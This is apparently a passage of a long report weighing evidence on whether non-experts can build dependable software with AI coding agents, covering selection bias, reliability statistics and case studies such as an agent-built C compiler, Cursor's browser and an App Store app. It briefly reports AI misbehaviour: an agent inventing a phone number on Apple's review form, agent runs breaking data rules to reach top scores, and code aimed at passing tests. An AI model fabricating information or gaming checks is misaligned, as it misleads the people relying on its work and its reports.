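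Another explanation is that AI improves more easily on benchmarks than on work in the world, because benchmarks consist mostly of checkable tasks, which suit AI training. METR's latest tests included some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff considered none of those tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The Metaculus tournament supports this explanation better than the public claims do, because the same forecasters underestimated benchmark results and overestimated other things.

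But fast progress on benchmarks causes forecasting errors only if forecasters fail to allow for it. By the end of 2024 the AI Digest respondents were allowing for it, and they predicted too much progress on the software faults benchmark. *AI 2027* also overestimated progress on that benchmark, predicting 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. So unexpectedly fast progress explains the 2022 errors well but explains less about recent errors by people who follow AI closely, although the forecasts of LEAP's experts were still too low this year.

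Slow adoption could explain why claims about jobs turn out wrong even when the technology works. Replacing half of white-collar workers would take years of changes in how companies operate, however capable Manus was. Cotra's forecast about the child's party may be a small example. She thought AI already had every skill the job needed, but she could not find anyone using it that way. However, AI revenue grew nearly fivefold in 2025, faster than even an optimistic panel expected, which is evidence against this explanation. The growth shows that companies were not slow to buy AI, though it doesn't measure how much useful work they get from it.

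Slow adoption could make Cherny's claim that "everyone codes" come true late, but it would not affect the answers to the four questions in the section on resolution criteria, which are about what people can do once they have the tool. Weak judgement in the models would affect those answers a great deal, because an accountant without coding expertise can't easily supply the judgement the agent lacks.

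### How weak the base rate is

The State of AI Report got 33 of 69 predictions right, or 48%. As an estimate of how often AI predictions come true, that figure has a 95% interval of roughly 36% to 59%, assuming the predictions are independent. They are not, because a year of fast progress or heavy investment affects many of them together. If the results within each year's report had a correlation of 0.1, the 69 predictions would provide about as much information as 39 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 33% to 63%.

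The report's hit rate depends on how bold its team chose to be, which is a bigger problem than sampling error. The team deliberately predicts unlikely events because it argues that predicting an ordinary year would be accurate but uninformative. The published record gives verdicts rather than probabilities, so readers can't tell from it whether the team was overconfident.

The base rate depends heavily on which list of predictions is used. In the LessWrong review, one of 12 predictions was correct (8%, with an interval of about 1% to 35%). The correct one predicted that AI would fall short, so none of the ten forecasts of rapid progress fully came true. A forecaster assessing the claim that non-experts will match experts would start with a probability near zero if they treated it as a typical public claim, or near one half if they treated it as a State of AI prediction. Few predictions on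 either list are about what non-experts can do.

The forecast about a $1 billion training run missed its one-year deadline but would have succeeded with a longer one. If most failed one-year predictions were also just early, the success rate of one-year predictions will be too low a base rate for a question about the end of 2028, but not if they failed because the predicted event required something AI still can't do.

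### The forecasts closest to the prediction

Two forecasts are more relevant than any of these averages. The AI Digest question with the 30% forecast asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to "high". A model could qualify by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat, or by giving meaningful help to "anyone with basic training in a relevant field". Epoch AI says many forecasters were right to doubt that models would help experts develop new threats, but wrong to doubt that they would help people with only basic training.

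This is the clearest case of a panel underestimating how much AI could help people without expertise. However, OpenAI determined the outcome by rating its own model, which did not require testing whether beginners could complete the work. In the laboratory trial described earlier, AI from mid-2025 did not raise the number of novices who finished, which shows that such a rating can be more favourable than a direct test.

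Cotra's two forecasts about game design are even more relevant to expertise, because they concern finished software that AI makes from one paragraph of plain description. Writing that paragraph takes no programming skill, and the results are compared with games that people made. The easier forecast concerned a simple choose-your-own-adventure game with two hours of play, as good as the worst ones that sell. The harder one concerned a game as good as an acclaimed title. By August, AI had probably met the easier standard but clearly had not met the harder one.

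That result broadly fits the sceptics' view that non-experts can produce acceptable software well before they can produce excellent software. It may already be out of date, since Willison says AI got much better at making games in September and October. It also rests on Cotra's judgement of what AI could do, and she suspected that the games on sale had involved more than one paragraph of human revision. A game of this kind has no card numbers to leak and needs little maintenance, so neither forecast helps much in predicting what will happen with the online shop or the business system.

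## What one successful demonstration can show

Suppose the accountant posts a video of an online shop she built in a weekend with a coding agent. The video is a demonstration, a published example of software built with an AI coding tool and offered as evidence of what the tool makes possible. Viewers could use it to support three different claims: that a shop like this can be built this way, that the method usually works, or that people without expertise can do it.

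If the accountant's shop is real, her video proves only that it is possible to build one under the conditions she worked in. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao gives a template for claims about AI's ability in mathematics, with blanks for the tools, tasks, expense, human supervision and success rate. The video shows the tool and the task, and perhaps the expense and supervision, but not the success rate.

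Viewers would need to know how many attempts failed before they could claim that building a shop this way usually works. They would also need to know how other non-experts did before they could claim that people without expertise can do it, because the woman who built this one may be unusually good at it. If a professional programmer had built the shop, the video would contain no direct evidence about non-experts.

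### One success out of how many attempts?

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If *N* people try independently, the chance that they all fail is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so:

Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If 300 accountants each try to build a shop (*N* = 300) and each attempt has a 1% chance of working (*p* = 1%), the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%, the same as the chance of an error in the spreadsheet with 300 formulas. If only the accountants who succeed post videos, viewers could see the same video whether the tool works 1% of the time or half the time.

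A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another, by dividing the evidence's probability under the first by its probability under the second. Suppose a journalist picks one accountant before the accountant tries the tool and promises to report the result either way. The accountant has a 50% chance of succeeding if the tool works half the time and a 1% chance if it works 1% of the time, so a success favours "half the time" by 50 to 1. But if viewers learn only that at least one of 300 accountants succeeded, the chances of that are almost 100% and about 95%, and the ratio is about 1.05 to 1.

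By Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies her earlier odds by the ratio to get her new odds. Suppose she starts with a 20% probability that the tool works half the time and an 80% probability that it works 1% of the time, or odds of 1 to 4. The table shows her new probability that the tool works half the time after she sees one success, for different numbers of attempts from which that success was chosen.

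| Attempts | Chance of at least one success if the tool works 1% of the time | Likelihood ratio | New probability that it works half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50 | 93% |
| 10 | 10% | 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 63% | 1.6 | 28% |
| 300 | 95% | 1.05 | 21% |

More videos don't solve the problem unless she knows the number of attempts. Ten successes out of 300 would be strong evidence against a 1% success rate, which would produce at least that many only about one time in a thousand. Ten out of 3,000 would be fewer than the 30 expected at that rate. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions to mathematical problems "a numerator without a denominator".

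AI's success rate on the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős was near 1% for a time. In early 2026, when solutions by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro were going viral, a database of attempts put the rate at 1% to 2%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. To count failures as well as successes, Adamczewski and Bloom fixed a list of 68 problems that were still open in August, gave each of five models $300 per problem, and reported every result. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored 0%. Bloom had picked the problems for their difficulty and interest, so these scores are weak evidence of how the models would do on easier ones.

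Even a careful test can report a score that combines the best results of several systems. Tao describes the second round of First Proof, in which experts marked four AI systems' solutions to ten unpublished research problems. For seven of the problems, at least one of the four systems got a passing grade.

Selection can mislead viewers even if every video is honest. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a salesman who may say only true things about a box that might contain a diamond, but may leave things out. A listener has to consider what the salesman would have said if the box were empty. Similarly, viewers of the accountant's video have to consider whether they would have seen one like it even if most such attempts failed.

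The same problem occurs in medical research. If ten teams test a drug that does nothing, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one team gets a positive result is about 40%. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, used this reasoning to argue that isolated discoveries become less trustworthy as more teams enter a field. He also gave artificial intelligence as an example of a field where researchers report only their "best" results. Unlike a false positive, the accountant's shop is real, so viewers who see only the successes are misled only about how often such attempts succeed.

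Replication helps in both cases. In a reply to Ioannidis, Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) showed that repeating a study makes a true finding easier to recognise. They cite a survey in which only six of 166 reported links between genes and diseases, each studied at least three times, were consistently replicated. The forecaster who reached 21% after seeing the best of 300 attempts would raise her probability to 93% if one more attempt, announced beforehand, succeeded.

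### How many successes in a row?

An attempt chosen in advance still leaves the success rate very uncertain. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give a formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. With *n* patients, the highest rate of side effects compatible with that result at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). If a failed attempt takes the place of a side effect, the lowest success rate compatible with *n* successes in a row is:

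Lowest compatible success rate = 0.05^(1/*n*)

One success in one attempt is compatible with a success rate as low as 5%. Ruling out rates below 50% takes 5 successes in a row, ruling out rates below 90% takes 29, and ruling out rates below 99% takes 299. If the one success is the best of 300 attempts, the lowest compatible rate falls to about 1 in 6,000.

The usual formula for error bars is useless here because, after one success in one attempt, it estimates a 100% success rate with no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that such error bars often fail in small tests of AI models, and that Wilson and Bayesian intervals are more reliable. For a single success, these intervals would put the lower limit nearer 20% than 5%, which still leaves the success rate very uncertain.

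### Would it work again?

All these calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but some tasks are much easier for a model than others. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), Li, Ko and colleagues gave models 507 business tasks, such as refunding part of an order or changing a booking, and ran each task 20 times. The small open model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 52% of attempts. It completed 89% of the tasks at least once, but only 11% every time. Showing only the best of its 20 attempts at each task would make it look far more dependable than it was.

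Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. If it had a 66.5% chance on every task, it would complete a given task 20 times in a row only about 3 times in 10,000, so it must be very reliable on some tasks and poor on others. If a randomly chosen attempt by Opus 5 succeeds, there is a 71% chance that the task is one it completed every time (47.5 ÷ 66.5). For Qwen, the chance is 21%. One success by a strong model can therefore provide considerable evidence that it would complete the same task again, but little evidence about how it would do on other tasks.

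Coding agents behave similarly to the agents in that study, which used business systems. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 succeeded in 43% of its attempts at jobs such as writing tests and reorganising code, and completed 29% of the jobs in all three attempts. If every job had been equally hard, it would have completed only 8% of them in all three attempts.

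An agent's average score can stay stable while its results on individual tasks vary. When *EvoWeb* (2026) repeated a test in which agents build and extend 32 web applications, Claude Fable 5's overall grade hardly changed across three runs. *AgentLens* (2026) looked at individual scenarios with a weaker model, GLM-5.1. The model's overall score varied by only about one point in 100, but it got mixed results on 16 of the 32 scenarios. It passed 15 of the others in all five runs and failed one every time.

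Unreliability matters less to a user who can recognise a good result. If a tool works half the time and the accountant tries five times, she has a 97% chance of at least one success, by the same formula that explains why published successes are misleading. But she has to know which attempt to keep. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents try 312 times to improve a program that predicts flight delays. Ten runs broke the task's rules about using data, including the seven with the highest scores, so someone who kept the top-scoring program would have chosen a flawed one. Once the researchers removed those ten runs, keeping the best of three attempts reliably gave a better program than a single attempt.

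### What else a demonstration can hide

The builder may have supplied expertise that viewers don't see. A programmer who types "build me a shop" may add that the server must check each price, a detail few accountants would think of. The wording of a request can also matter, and a video shows only the wording that worked. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures reliability partly by whether an agent does as well when a user says "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

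Livestreams are harder to cherry-pick than edited videos, because the audience watches before anyone knows the outcome. Huang and colleagues cite a study of livestreamed vibe coding in which one user with no professional experience pasted 31 error messages in a row into the tool without understanding them. That was in 2025, and current agents read their own error messages, so this should be rarer now.

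Most published accounts leave out discarded attempts. Fawzy and colleagues collected 132 descriptions of experiences from accounts of vibe coding. Of these, 64% described instant success and 11% described sessions that broke down or that the user abandoned. These percentages reflect what people choose to write about, so they don't measure how often attempts succeed. A single run can also contain discarded attempts. *Transect* (2026) points out that the final score of a long run doesn't show the strategies an agent dropped or any attempts to game the test.

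Experts may also have written the specification or the tests, which define what the program should do in awkward cases. The accountant would have to decide those cases herself or rely on the agent to point them out.

An existing product can provide the same help. Many online shops have public code that a model may have learned from in training, so a working shop is weaker evidence that the model could build a program unlike any that exists. Adamczewski and Bloom dealt with this in mathematics by using only open problems, which have no complete published solution for a model to reproduce. A software test could require a program with no close equivalent, although it is harder than in mathematics to establish that none exists.

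Some faults appear only after people start using or changing the software. *FlowCheck* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and the commercial service Lovable by having each build four web applications and then make three rounds of changes. It found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every application and every system. A video of the first version would not have shown any fault that a later change introduced. Poor code structure is even harder to see. On the SWE Atlas tasks that involved reorganising code, every model passed the tests 60% to 80% of the time, but pass rates were roughly 15 to 40 points lower on a review of quality, which included how easy the code was to maintain.

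Builders could disclose many of these things but seldom disclose them all. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed long, realistic tests of AI agents, including one in which agents built a compiler for the programming language C. Almost every test lacked a clear statement of what it measured, a record of human interventions, public logs, or the cost alongside the result. Reported costs ranged from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars.

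### The case for demonstrations

One genuine success refutes the claim that something is impossible. It is also strong evidence against very low success rates. Suppose a sceptic thinks that only one non-expert in 100,000 could build a working shop with an agent. At least one success in 300 attempts would favour a rate of 1% over the sceptic's by more than 300 to 1. A video of that success should therefore change the sceptic's mind a great deal, even though it barely helps a forecaster choose between 1% and 50%.

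Demonstrations can also reveal an AI ability before benchmarks do. Kapoor and colleagues explain that the compiler cost about $20,000 to build, so nobody could afford to repeat such a project hundreds of times for a benchmark. Benchmarks also count failures that have little to do with the ability being tested, such as getting stuck on a web form designed to keep out bots. In a demonstration, a person can get the agent past such obstacles. This help makes the result less representative of typical performance but a better measure of the best that current agents can do.

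Kapoor and colleagues argue that what agents can now do only under favourable conditions may soon become common, so a demonstration gives early warning. Results from Li and colleagues partly support this. On their business tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 32% of attempts and the newer Opus 5 in 66.5%. On the car insurance tasks, the rate rose from 8% to 66%. But newer models don't always do better. GPT-6 Astra scored 58% overall, compared with 65% for the older GPT-5.4.

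Rabanser and colleagues are less optimistic about how quickly reliability follows. They tested 15 models released over two years and found that large gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. They deliberately measure reliability separately from ability, so a weak model that always fails the same tasks can count as consistent. A non-expert would benefit from a higher success rate even if the remaining failures were no more predictable, but would still struggle to know when to distrust the tool.

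The usefulness of a single success therefore depends on the date in the forecaster's question. One success from an unknown number of attempts is almost worthless for estimating what most non-experts can do this month. It is more useful for a question about the end of 2028, because it shows that no basic obstacle makes the task impossible, and better models may turn a rare success into a common one. She still can't infer from it how long that will take.

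### The opposite mistake

Treating one public failure as proof that AI can't do something is the same error in reverse. By Carter and Woolson's formula, one failure in one attempt is compatible with a success rate as high as 95%. Selection matters here too, because if a tool succeeds 99% of the time and 300 people each use it once, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them has a failure to post.

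A failure can also become outdated because a better model could easily succeed at the same task, whereas a success remains proof that the task is possible. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that even a careful measurement of how often a model succeeds at least once in many attempts "neither predicts nor bounds" what it could achieve after further training. Someone who cites a failure should therefore say which model it involved, how much time and money the agent had, and whether anyone has tried again.

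One failure can still refute the claim that a tool always works, and for some software that is the claim that matters. If the accountant's shop leaks its customers' card numbers, that shows she could build a shop that seemed to work and open it to the public without her or the agent preventing the leak. It doesn't rule out that non-experts can build safe shops.

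## Public demonstrations of AI-built software, case by case

Few public demonstrations are documented in enough detail to separate the AI's work from the person's. Most of the ones that are come from 2026, and professional programmers or researchers directed the most ambitious of them. A forecaster can use these detailed accounts to list what the expert contributed and ask whether the accountant could have contributed it herself.

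### A C compiler for $20,000

In February 2026, Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler of about 100,000 lines. It can compile Linux, several large databases and the game Doom, and it passes 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

Nicholas Carlini is a researcher at Anthropic who used to look for security holes in companies' products. The agents wrote the compiler, and he put most of his effort into their tests and working environment. He collected good compiler tests, wrote scripts that tried the new compiler on well-known programs, and added tests when he saw the agents repeating a kind of mistake. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he set up automatic checks to block such changes.

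He also designed the tests around the model's weaknesses. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so his tests printed a few lines and saved the rest to a file. The agents could not tell how much time had passed and would spend hours on testing, so he added an option to run a random 1% or 10% of the tests.

His expertise mattered most when the agents reached Linux. All 16 got stuck on the same bug, and each overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini got them unstuck by using GCC, an established C compiler he could trust. He wrote a script that compiled most of Linux's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting system worked, the fault was not in Claude's share of the files. If it failed, the script gave some of those files back to GCC and tried again to narrow down the fault. The agents could then fix different bugs in different files.

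The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000, not counting Carlini's time. He had given earlier Claude models the same task. The first Opus 4 models barely produced a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. Because he reported these failures, readers can see that the success came with a better model and was not just the luckiest of many comparable attempts.

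Carlini listed many of the compiler's faults himself. It relies on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produces run more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimisations switched off. He tried hard to fix several of the faults, but new features and fixes often broke things that had worked.

Anthropic published the code, so outsiders could check it. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, on which many modern compilers are based, compared the compiler to what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. He found the overall structure sound, but thought several design choices were aimed at passing the tests rather than solving the general problem, and doubted that the compiler would work well on programs unlike those in its tests. Kapoor and colleagues note that the first fault a user reported was that it would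 not compile "hello world", the tiny program that beginners write first.

This demonstration shows what an expert could get from agents in early 2026, but it is little evidence of what a non-expert could get. The accountant could not have devised the comparison with GCC, and she has no equivalent of GCC, because no existing program gives the right answer for her clients' payments. Newer agents may need less expert help, since Fable 5 has built its own tools to trace a fault. But Carlini's account doesn't show whether an agent would set up tests as good as his for someone who didn't know to ask for them.

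### Cursor's browser

A month earlier, the coding-tool company Cursor had announced a web browser that agents wrote in about a week. Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents had produced over a million lines of code. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote on X that the browser "kind of works", and the post got more than six million views, according to Goldman (2026) in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*.

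The agents had, in the words of the headline on Goldman's article, "no human help" only during the week in which they ran, when Wilson Lin, the Cursor engineer in charge, could stop them but not redirect them. Lin had helped before that week. He first tried giving all agents equal status, but they blocked each other's access to shared files, so 20 agents got only as much done as two or three. When he removed the blocking, they avoided difficult tasks. He then divided them into planners, which created tasks, and workers, which carried them out. He also experimented extensively with the prompts.

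In *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin says he also gave the agents a copy of the official web standards, which specify in great detail how a browser should behave. They could check their work by comparing screenshots of their pages with correct images, which he also provided. The agents therefore had both a specification and a test, the two things non-experts find hard to supply.

Lin began the project in November 2025 as a personal experiment with single agents. Cursor's later research lasted about three weeks and included several runs, but he doesn't say how many. The cost is even less clear. Lin's post mentions "trillions of tokens" (the word fragments models read and write), while Kapoor and colleagues estimate about three billion tokens and $10,000 to $50,000. Their estimate looks too low, because a screen that Lin showed Willison the following week indicated that one machine,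 working on one part of the browser, had read 12.9 billion tokens in 46 hours. At the average price per token that Carlini paid, one trillion tokens would cost about $9 million, although Cursor used a different model and may have paid much less.

Outside developers soon tried to run the browser. Two days after the announcement, the pseudonymous developer embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the code failed to compile, with 34 errors. The developer tried the last 100 saved versions, found none that compiled cleanly, and concluded that the browser had apparently never worked.

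Three days later, Willison got the browser running with instructions that Cursor had just added, as he reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026). Google's home page looked mostly right, but the buttons were badly styled and there was a huge plus sign near one of them. His blog was readable, with a misplaced quotation mark.

Lin's explanation accounts for both results. He let the agents save versions with small errors because requiring every version to compile would have slowed them all down, and he says other agents usually fixed the errors a few versions later. At the peak, the agents saved thousands of versions an hour, so 100 versions could cover only a few minutes of work. The critic was right that Cursor had published something nobody outside the company could run, but 100 versions were too few to show that it had never run.

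Outsiders also found that "from scratch" was an exaggeration. The agents had used an existing library for some of the page layout, which Lin had neither intended nor forbidden. They had also switched off JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, because their own version wasn't ready. gterzian, a developer who offered to advise Cursor on its next attempt, found that the code for redrawing pages did not follow the web standards, even though the agents had a copy of them.

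Lin says he built the browser to study how agents work together, not for people to use. It still shows which faults a non-expert could find. The accountant would notice the floating plus sign, but not that the redrawing code broke the standards until a page went wrong, and even then she might blame the page.

### One engineer with one agent

Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports that the critic, embedding-shapes, then built a rival browser by directing a single agent for three days. It had 20,000 lines of code, about one-eightieth as many as Cursor's browser had by then. It used no outside code libraries, although it relied on the operating system to draw text and images. Willison doesn't give the cost or say whether there were earlier attempts. In a brief independent check, he opened his own blog in the browser and found everything in the right place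 except for one missing picture.

The comparison is too loose to show that a skilled engineer's guidance was worth as much as thousands of agents. Lin was studying how to coordinate agents, so he had no reason to use as few as possible, and his critic had seen Cursor's result before starting. Nobody tested how many web pages each browser could display. Measuring what the engineer's skill added would require giving a non-expert the same agent for the same three days.

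The small browser shows that a million lines of code is not in itself an achievement. Earlier that month, Willison had predicted that somebody would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029. After seeing Cursor's browser, he thought he might have been three years too pessimistic. After seeing the small browser, he raised his prediction: a small team would build a browser good enough for everyday use. He could revise his forecast because he had seen the code run on his own computer, while people who had seen only Cursor's video had much less evidence.

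### An app in Apple's App Store

In the usual AI test, a computer marks hundreds of short tasks and reports an average. Projects like Carlini's and Lin's don't fit this format, and Kapoor and colleagues call them open-world evaluations. Researchers typically give an agent one long, realistic task, let people help when it meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, and then study the record of what it did. A project can qualify without every typical feature, as the compiler does even though its agents had no internet access.

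Kapoor and 16 other researchers from universities, government, nonprofits and industry set up a project called CRUX to run such evaluations regularly. For its first experiment, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the code than in the publishing process, which includes proving the developer's identity, posting a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and dealing with its reviewers.

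The team, mostly AI researchers, spent about eight hours and $50 preparing a virtual Mac, the agent's accounts and a system to record its actions. They rehearsed twice, stopping before submission each time, and fixed the problems they found. Then they made one full attempt with Claude Opus 4.6, running in an agent program called OpenClaw.

The agent took 45 minutes and spent $25 to build an app for breathing exercises, write and publish its privacy policy, complete the forms and submit the app. Apple took ten days to approve it, and the agent spent about $975 checking its status every few minutes. Partway through, without being asked, the agent started to delegate the checks to smaller helper agents and keep shorter notes, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. Most of the $1,000 total was therefore avoidable, and the total is a poor guide to what it costs to build an app.

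People stepped in five times, but the team blames the agent for only one of these interventions, when it could not find login details it had been given earlier. The other four were for a crash of OpenClaw and for steps that Apple's rules or the team's own required a person to take. The agent's other error was to invent a phone number for Apple's review form instead of asking for one. Nobody noticed until the researchers read the logs. They had told the agent they would count unnecessary requests for help, and they suspect this encouraged it to make the number up.

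Apple's reviewers were independent, but they approved the app despite the false phone number, a sound switch that did nothing and a badly formatted screenshot. Their approval shows that the app met the store's minimum standard, not that an expert would have been satisfied with it. The team did not report how the app fared with users.

This demonstration required the least coding expertise of them all while the agent was working. The accountant could ask for a breathing app and approve a login. She would have struggled with the eight hours of preparation, though a commercial service could do much of that for her. But a breathing app doesn't store bank statements or take payments, so the agent's success is little evidence of whether she could publish software in which a hidden fault would matter.

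### Reporting what people contributed

After this experiment and a survey of ten earlier ones, Kapoor and colleagues proposed six rules for open-world evaluations. One is to record when, why and how a person intervened. Evaluators should also separate help with incidental obstacles from help that made up for a weakness in the agent, which takes judgement. For example, the CRUX team counted the crash as an infrastructure fault but said that others might disagree.

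Another rule is to analyse and publish the agent's logs. Outsiders can't repeat a ten-day run exactly, but they can use the logs to check the researchers' account and look for things they missed. Without logs, nobody would have known about the phone number. Some errors may still go unnoticed, because the record of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, more than anyone could read.

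The remaining rules are to rehearse first, monitor the agent as it works, report the cost, and state exactly which ability the evaluation is meant to measure. Kapoor and colleagues think that neglecting this last rule caused much of the argument about the compiler and Cursor's browser. Admirers were impressed that agents could work productively for days, while critics were judging whether anyone would want to use the result, so both could be right.

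None of these rules covers what the person directing the agent knew, which is important to the question about non-experts. The survey accurately describes the human role in Cursor's browser as "setup-only", but Lin's setup included the web standards, the reference images and an arrangement of agents that he found by trial and error. A list of interventions during the run would have been empty, so a reader could have concluded that anyone might have built the browser.

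In another project from the survey, an engineer at the internet company Cloudflare used AI to rebuild Next.js, a popular toolkit for making websites, for about $1,100. The engineer reported that the new version covered 94% of the original's functions. Later analyses found security weaknesses and pointed out how much this project, too, had depended on tests and software that people had already written.

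For such reports to help judge the prediction, evaluators would have to add the person's training, all their instructions, and any tests or reference material they provided. Carlini and Lin disclosed much of this because they were writing for other engineers, who wanted to know how to do the same.

### Small programs for personal use

Ian Bogost's apps are much closer to the accountant's program. Bogost, a game designer and academic, made more than a dozen programs with AI in about a year. He described them in an essay for *The Atlantic*, translated into Chinese in 虎嗅网's *AI编程的悲剧，并不只在于它杀死了软件* (2026). One, Beanslaw, is an iPhone app for recording whether he prefers the beans or the coleslaw at each barbecue restaurant. It has a searchable map, a tutorial and a filter that leaves out Korean and Brazilian barbecue. Another, Taptimer, is an Apple Watch timer that adds 30 seconds with each tap.

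Bogost learned to program in his first year of school and once did it professionally, but he had written little code for years. By the definition used here, he is an expert who was out of practice. Beanslaw took him two days of occasional work, and he estimates that it would once have taken weeks of full-time work. Apple charges developers $99 a year, but he doesn't say what he spent on AI. He mentions that failed projects no longer bother him, so he had some, but he doesn't say how many.

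Hardly anyone besides Bogost has checked his programs. A friend who tried Beanslaw asked why it didn't show other people's ratings, and Bogost added them in about an hour, but he never released the app. He uses Taptimer every day. It vibrates only once when the time is up because Apple reserves continuous vibration for its own timer, a limit that coding expertise could not have removed.

His account is more useful as a record of the knowledge he needed. He had to understand Apple's development tools well enough to use ChatGPT's code, and he had to know how to get a finished app onto his phone. He also had to know how to show restaurant pictures from the review site Yelp without accidentally running up a bill of thousands of dollars, a risk the accountant might never have thought of.

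But ChatGPT also supplied some knowledge that Bogost lacked. When he wanted to store other people's ratings, it told him about an Apple service that made this simple, and then wrote the code. The CRUX agent later handled Apple's tools and forms itself, which is much of what Bogost had needed his experience for the previous summer. Neither case shows whether an agent would have warned him about risks such as the Yelp bill.

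The person closest to a non-expert in these accounts is a friend of James Somers, a professional programmer who wrote about him in *The New Yorker* in 2023. According to the introduction that 虎嗅网 printed with Bogost's essay, the friend knew only a little about programming. With GPT-4, he took a few hours to make an iPhone app that Somers had never managed to build. But Somers may not have tried very hard, and the anecdote omits how well the app worked, whether anybody tested it, and how many other attempts had failed.

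### The cases compared

| Software | Who directed it | Cost and attempts | Independent check | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Security researcher | Just under $20,000; earlier models had failed | Yes, Lattner read the code | Users reported faults |
| Cursor's browser | Software engineer | Cost unclear; several runs | Yes, outside developers compiled and ran it | Users reported faults |
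| One-agent browser | Software engineer | Three days; cost and attempts unknown | Brief, Willison tried it | No follow-up reported |
| CRUX breathing app | AI researchers | About $1,000; two rehearsals, one full attempt | Limited, Apple approved it | No follow-up reported |
| Bogost's apps | Former professional programmer | Two days for Beanslaw; failures not counted | No, one friend tried Beanslaw | He uses Taptimer daily |
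| Somers's friend's app | Someone who knew a little programming | A few hours; attempts unknown | None reported | No follow-up reported |

None of the six programs was clearly the work of a non-expert, though Somers's friend may count as one, depending on how he had learned the little he knew. Independent observers looked at four of the six, but they closely examined the code of only two, the compiler and Cursor's browser. Those are also the only two with outside reports from after release, and these mostly cover the first few weeks. Nobody measured how often any of the programs failed over several months, or how easily their makers could change them.

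Non-experts are missing from these demonstrations partly because of a selection effect. Compilers and browsers attract expert reviewers because they are hard to build, and people who attempt one usually know what it has to do. If an accountant builds a program that finds duplicate payments, no expert like Lattner will read its code. Non-experts may well have built thousands of good programs and thousands of bad ones that never received this kind of attention. Checking this would take records from many users or audits of many apps.

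GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 are now well behind the best models, and Somers's friend used a model from 2023. A non-expert today might do better than these cases suggest, because the agents make fewer mistakes and need less preparation. That would matter most for the first of the four forecasting questions, which concerns a personal tool similar to Taptimer. None of the six programs takes card payments or does a company's accounts, so even if a much better agent succeeded at the same projects, the questions about the shop and the business system would remain open.

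## Records of use, surveys and audits of what non-experts build

Companies that run coding agents have records of what their users do, including failed attempts that users would be unlikely to post about. These records cover far more people than any collection of demonstrations, but they seldom show what happened to the software afterwards. Surveys and security audits provide some of that information.

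### How Claude rated 400,000 sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. To protect users' privacy, one of the company's models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the transcripts and answered set questions about each session, and the researchers saw only totals for groups of users.

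The model rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It considered how precisely the person gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. It also inferred the person's occupation from clues such as file names, documents and vocabulary, which it could do in about 70% of sessions. It was instructed not to treat coding as evidence of a coding job, so a lawyer who built a script to find missing contract clauses would still count as a lawyer.

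The model first classified each session by whether the person had achieved their goal fully, partly or not at all. It then checked for hard evidence of success, such as passing tests, code saved to the project's history, or the user's explicit confirmation. A session was a "verified success" only if the model classified it as successful and found at least one piece of this evidence. If the accountant got her duplicate-payment program and closed the window without saying whether it worked, the session might count as a success but not a verified one.

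In the table of results, the two occupation columns cover only sessions that produced code, and all the figures exclude sessions with no clear goal.

| | Novice at the task | Intermediate to expert | Other occupations | Software occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% | 29% | 34% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% | 88% | 89% |

Most of the benefit of expertise came between the novice and intermediate levels. Novices were also much more likely to give up. Among sessions that ran into trouble, such as an error or a failed test, 19% of novices' sessions ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% of everyone else's.

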